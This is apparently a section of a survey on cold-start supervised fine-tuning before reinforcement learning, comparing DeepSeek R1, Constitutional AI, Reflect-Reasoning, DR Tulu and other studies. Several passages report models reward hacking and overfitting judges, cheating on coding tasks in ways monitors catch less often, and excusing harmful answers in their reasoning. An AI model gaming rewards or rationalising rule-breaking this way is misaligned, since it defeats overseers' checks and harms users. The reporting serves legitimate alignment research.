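DeepSeek has published the fullest account of a cold start that used rewriting. Its R1-Zero model, trained without SFT, solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's output as raw material for the cold start of a second model, R1.

1. The researchers gathered thousands of reasoning problems and sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero.
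2. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer and a readable format. A mathematics program compared the answers, and simple rules caught repetition and mixed languages.
3. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, rewrote the reasoning that remained and added a readable solution.

Annotators first rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model, given these rewrites as examples in its prompt, then rewrote more reasoning in the same style, and people checked everything it produced.

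The filter came before the rewriting, so a rewrite could still damage a correct solution. To guard against this, the instructions to DeepSeek-V3 include "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question" and, in the prompt for the final solution, "Do not add new reasoning steps or conclusions not shown in the original." The prompts don't include a request for a critique, because the rewriting was meant to change how the reasoning reads without changing its content.

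DeepSeek describes its motive for the cold start as mainly "product-driven", because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it sounds like a person thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 says "I" more often, so the drift caused by the cold start was intentional. The researchers warn that this style may win unwarranted trust, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects patterns they designed, not human-like intelligence. They also concede that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people would think to write.

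### R1's scores at each stage

R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning. In the table, IFEval tests instruction following. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. AIME and CNMO are mathematics competitions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after the cold start | After the first RL | After the second SFT | Final R1 |
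|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

R1 and R1-Zero started from the same base model, which scored 15.6 on AIME. The cold start raised that score by 43 points, about 70% of what R1-Zero gained over 10,400 steps of RL. R1 still depended on the compute used for those steps, because R1-Zero wrote the solutions in the cold-start data. The researchers describe R1's lower mathematics scores after the cold start, compared with R1-Zero's, as a partial loss of reasoning ability and blame the small dataset. But R1-Zero is not an earlier stage of R1, so this comparison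 doesn't show that the cold start reduced R1's ability.

The first round of RL recovered most of the difference on AIME, but the final R1 still scored 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below it on GPQA. One possible explanation is that human-style reasoning restricts the model, as DeepSeek's remark about raw reasoning suggests. Another is the extra reward R1 received for keeping its reasoning in one language, which DeepSeek found lowered performance slightly. A third is that R1 also had to learn writing and general conversation. The competition scores each come from a single year, so a few problems can change them. DeepSeek's table doesn't include a model trained on the same filtered solutions without the rewriting, which would directly test whether the rewriting lowered the scores.

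DeepSeek used much less rewriting for the second round of SFT. About 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples were reasoning examples. To produce these, the researchers sampled answers from the model after its first round of RL and kept the correct ones. If the reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, they dropped it instead of repairing it. This fits the earlier calculation that sampling works better than rewriting once good drafts are common.

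The last round of RL produced the jump on AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, and some of it may be judge overfitting. The helpfulness reward came from a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, which DeepSeek-V3 had judged using a prompt in ArenaHard's format. As precautions, the researchers kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall and used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

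### Constitutional AI's second stage

In Constitutional AI, the model trained on revisions was the starting point for RL and also generated the pairs of answers used to train the reward model. Bai and colleagues suspected that using one model for both would help, because the reward model would then be trained on answers like those it had to score early in RL. For each pair, another model chose the less harmful answer according to a randomly drawn principle. This gave one comparison per red-team prompt, and the researchers added a somewhat smaller number of human comparisons about helpfulness.

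After RL, crowdworkers found the model significantly more harmless than both the model trained on revisions and the models trained with human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. The model almost never evaded sensitive questions, and usually explained its objections instead.

It is unclear how much this RL benefited from its starting point. The runs with human feedback started from a raw pretrained model but also used a different reward, so comparing against them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Bai and colleagues did not run their own RL stage from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on revisions. In earlier work on their human-feedback models, they had begun RL from a model trained by context distillation, but they dropped that step because it helped little compared with RL itself, so the starting point may have mattered little here too. Revisions may matter more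 for harmlessness, since a raw model seldom responds to a harmful request with a thoughtful objection that RL could strengthen.

Too much RL made the model harsh, and it began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user of their own worth. As with the repeated moral in the essays, this fault is noticeable only when reading many answers. The phrases appeared with overtraining, which suggests that the reward caused them. But Bai and colleagues did not report how often similar phrases occurred in the revisions, so the model may have first learned them from the cold-start data.

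Several changes seemed to help. The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 for the comparisons instead of just one. They also changed the judge's labels. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and RL on those labels produced more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the reward-model formula given earlier, a 99% preference corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the two scores, and a 60% preference to a difference of only 0.4. The judge still decides which answer is better, but the model gains much less reward by exaggerating whatever the judge preferred.

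### Reflect-Reasoning

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the drafts and critiques that Constitutional AI deletes before training, and then uses RL to improve them. The model receives a list of principles with each request. In a single output, it writes a draft, compares the draft with the principles, and then keeps or revises it. The aim is for the model to follow principles it never saw in training.

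For the SFT stage, the model about to be trained wrote the drafts, and GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions. Each example included 8 to 15 principles from a pool of 125. The researchers balanced the data so that two thirds of the examples contained a revision, because they wanted the model to try revising often.

The RL stage needed a more careful reward because, if a judge only compared each revision with its draft, the model could earn points by writing a bad draft and then fixing it. The judge therefore also compared the draft with an answer from the untrained model, and the reward fell if the draft lost. Other terms rewarded the correct format and penalised outputs longer than 512 tokens.

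Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training, then compared the answers with those of the untrained model. In one test, the untrained model had the principles in its system prompt. In the other, it also had instructions to criticise and revise its answer. These are the results for Tülu 3 8B on unseen principles:

| Training | Wins against system prompting | Wins against prompted critique and revision |
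|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| SFT and RL, with the untrained model as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| SFT and RL, with a stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

An even contest would give 50%, so SFT alone accounts for 28 points of the final 45-point lead over system prompting, and RL accounts for the other 17. RL also worked when the judge was the untrained 8B model, so a stronger judge is not essential. But the SFT data had already transferred some of GPT-4.1's skill.

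Win rates for the four other models were at least 82.5% against system prompting and at least 66.8% against prompted critique and revision. Some of the advantage over prompted critique and revision came from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90% of their drafts, while the models with prompting alone revised between 21% and 99%. When Bell and colleagues counted only cases in which both versions revised, the win rate for Olmo 3 7B fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance. The win rate for Tülu fell only slightly, from 86.9% to 82.9%.

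The researchers also hired 162 people to check the judge. In the comparisons they rated, the majority of raters preferred the trained model's answer 85.3% of the time, and the judge preferred it 91.3% of the time. The judge may be slightly too generous, although the difference could be chance. People agreed with the judge at least as often as they agreed with one another. This is better evidence than most studies of rewriting offer, but it covers only the Tülu model's answers.

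The trained models also write longer final answers, averaging 568 tokens across all five models, compared with 284 for prompted critique and revision. Tülu's were 64% longer. The win rate stayed much the same when Bell and colleagues looked only at cases where the trained model's answer was shorter, so length probably doesn't explain the preference. Computation is harder to dismiss as a factor in the comparison with system prompting, because the trained models generated about 1,424 tokens per request, including the draft and critique, against 238 for the untrained models with a system prompt.

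Bell and colleagues also trained a version of Olmo 3 7B with Constitutional AI, and their model beat it in 77.1% of comparisons when both had the principles in the prompt. The test favoured their method because it used new principles, while Constitutional AI trains a model on a fixed set. The paper compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, but not RL with and without SFT. It therefore shows that RL can build on a cold start made of critiques and revisions, but not how much worse RL would do without one.

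### The same RL from different starts

*DR Tulu* includes an ablation of the cold start, which applies the same RL, for up to 4,000 steps, to several versions of the same 8-billion-parameter research model. One version had no SFT. Others had SFT on all of the roughly 16,000 examples or on 5% of them, about 800. The examples were the filtered GPT-5 records described earlier, which no model had rewritten.

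RL without a cold start greatly improved the model, but it still ended up below the version that started with 5% of the cold-start data. The version that started with the full dataset did better still. The cold start took 136 GPU-hours, compared with 27,000 for the final RL run. Together, the cold start and RL raised the average score on four benchmarks from 31.9 to 65.6, and the cold start accounted for 22 of those 34 points.

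The version without SFT earned more reward during RL than the one with SFT but did much worse on the benchmarks, so choosing by training reward would have favored the worse model. One reason the researchers suggest is that the training rubrics differed from those in the benchmarks. Another is that the model may have learned to score well with the particular judge used in training. They also suspect that when all the sampled answers are poor, a judge chooses between them based on superficial features. If so, a cold start can protect against overfitting to the judge by giving it some good answers to reward. A cold start made from rewrites would do the same, provided the rewrites are good.

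A cold start's score after SFT can be a poor guide to how well the model will do after RL. In *DR Tulu*, the researchers took their trained model's answers that scored highly for content and citations and used them for another round of SFT. The extra round slightly improved the model, but after RL it did worse on two benchmarks than the version without it. *DR Tulu* does not explain why. The selected answers were on-policy data, which the experiments on forgetting favour, but training a model on its own best answers may also leave less variety for RL to explore. A developer who rewrites a model's own drafts and trains on the best ones could run into the same problem.

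RL also undid part of what SFT had taught. Early in RL training, the model's outputs became shorter and it searched less often, then both increased again. The researchers think the model was first unlearning unsuccessful habits from the cold start.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar comparison for safety. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, then ran the same kind of RL on each in environments that reward harmless behaviour.

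| Version | Documents about the constitution | SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and agent tasks, mostly harmless uses such as coding |
| 2 | Yes | The same as version 1 |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality answers focused on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's own values and beliefs |

The versions that began better aligned kept their lead throughout RL, on both the blackmail-style tests and broader ones. All the versions improved, including the baseline, but the baseline did not catch up. The researchers conclude that the earlier training survived RL and worked well together with it. They were puzzled that RL made the models better at recalling facts about the constitution but not at answering open-ended questions about their values.

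This is encouraging for any cold start that aims at behaviour, but it provides little evidence about rewriting. Every version with high-quality SFT data had also trained on the documents, so no run tests the SFT data alone. The difficult-advice experiment did isolate a rewriting step, but its models had no RL stage after SFT. The rewards in the four runs also pushed in the same direction as the cold start, so both terms in the formula above favoured the same answers.

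### When the reward opposes the start

RL can also reward behavior that the cold start discouraged, often by accident, as when a coding test has a loophole. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it. Khursheed and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b. They first trained the model to follow a constitution, using synthetic documents, SFT by context distillation and a round of RL with a judge. They then trained both this model and the original gpt-oss-20b with RL that rewarded breaking the rules.

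In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests that had been reworded as mathematics problems. The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before reinforcement learning and 82% after 60 steps. The models trained on a constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and had caught up with the original model by 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts held the rate to 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm was about as slow to learn to give harmful answers, so the initial delay did not come from that rule.

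The training did change how the models explained themselves. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers. A cold start that teaches a model to discuss its principles may therefore make it better at excusing violations when later training rewards them, although a monitor could look for these excuses.

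In the other experiment, the models practised on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on a constitution also learned to cheat. On another set of coding tasks, monitors caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's. The constitution training held up better on tasks less like those RL rewarded. On simple writing tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, the models trained on a constitution cheated only about half as often as the original model.

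This is roughly what the formula predicts, with one exception. The constitution also contained two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies. The preference for cheeses mostly survived RL, but the preference for American companies often weakened, even in runs that didn't reward the opposite.

None of these models was trained on rewrites, which did much better than context distillation alone in the difficult-advice experiment, so behaviour from a better cold start might have lasted longer. But SFT on rewrites, like SFT on any other answers, only changes the output probabilities from which RL starts. If the reward consistently favours the opposite behaviour, a better start should mostly delay the change. The study is also limited because it used one 20-billion-parameter model, trained it only once on each constitution, and made the bad rewards far more direct than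 a developer's mistakes would usually be.

RL for ordinary skills falls between Anthropic's helpful rewards and these hostile ones, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later RL for capabilities, and other work in which some effects of alignment documents were lost during such RL.

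### Other developers' disclosures

Other developers mention rewriting only briefly. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists "self-revision" among its methods for synthetic data. A model criticises its own answers and improves them over several rounds, guided by rubrics for reasoning and factual accuracy. Microsoft used this data in pretraining and the stage just after it, so it isn't cold-start data in the strict sense. It may still have some of the same effect, because a model that has seen many revised answers before SFT is more likely to produce good ones when RL begins.

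For a smaller reasoning model, Microsoft resampled failed answers instead of repairing them. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), larger models wrote the reasoning, and rules and a judge rejected incorrect answers. The pipeline also kept the incorrect answers as the rejected responses in preference pairs for DPO. A rewriting pipeline can use failed drafts this way only if the developer stores them. Microsoft used this preference data only for an experimental model, not for the version it released.

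Descriptions like these are evidence that developers use a method, but not that it works. The Phi-4 report describes self-revision in one sentence, with no number of rounds, acceptance test or comparison with unrevised answers. Even DeepSeek, which publishes its prompts and its scores at every stage, gives the number of cold-start problems only as "thousands". It does not report what share of R1-Zero's solutions passed the filter, or how many of the model's rewrites the human checkers rejected. The number of rejected rewrites would be especially valuable, because it would show how often a strong model changes the content of a correct solution when asked only to make it easier to read.
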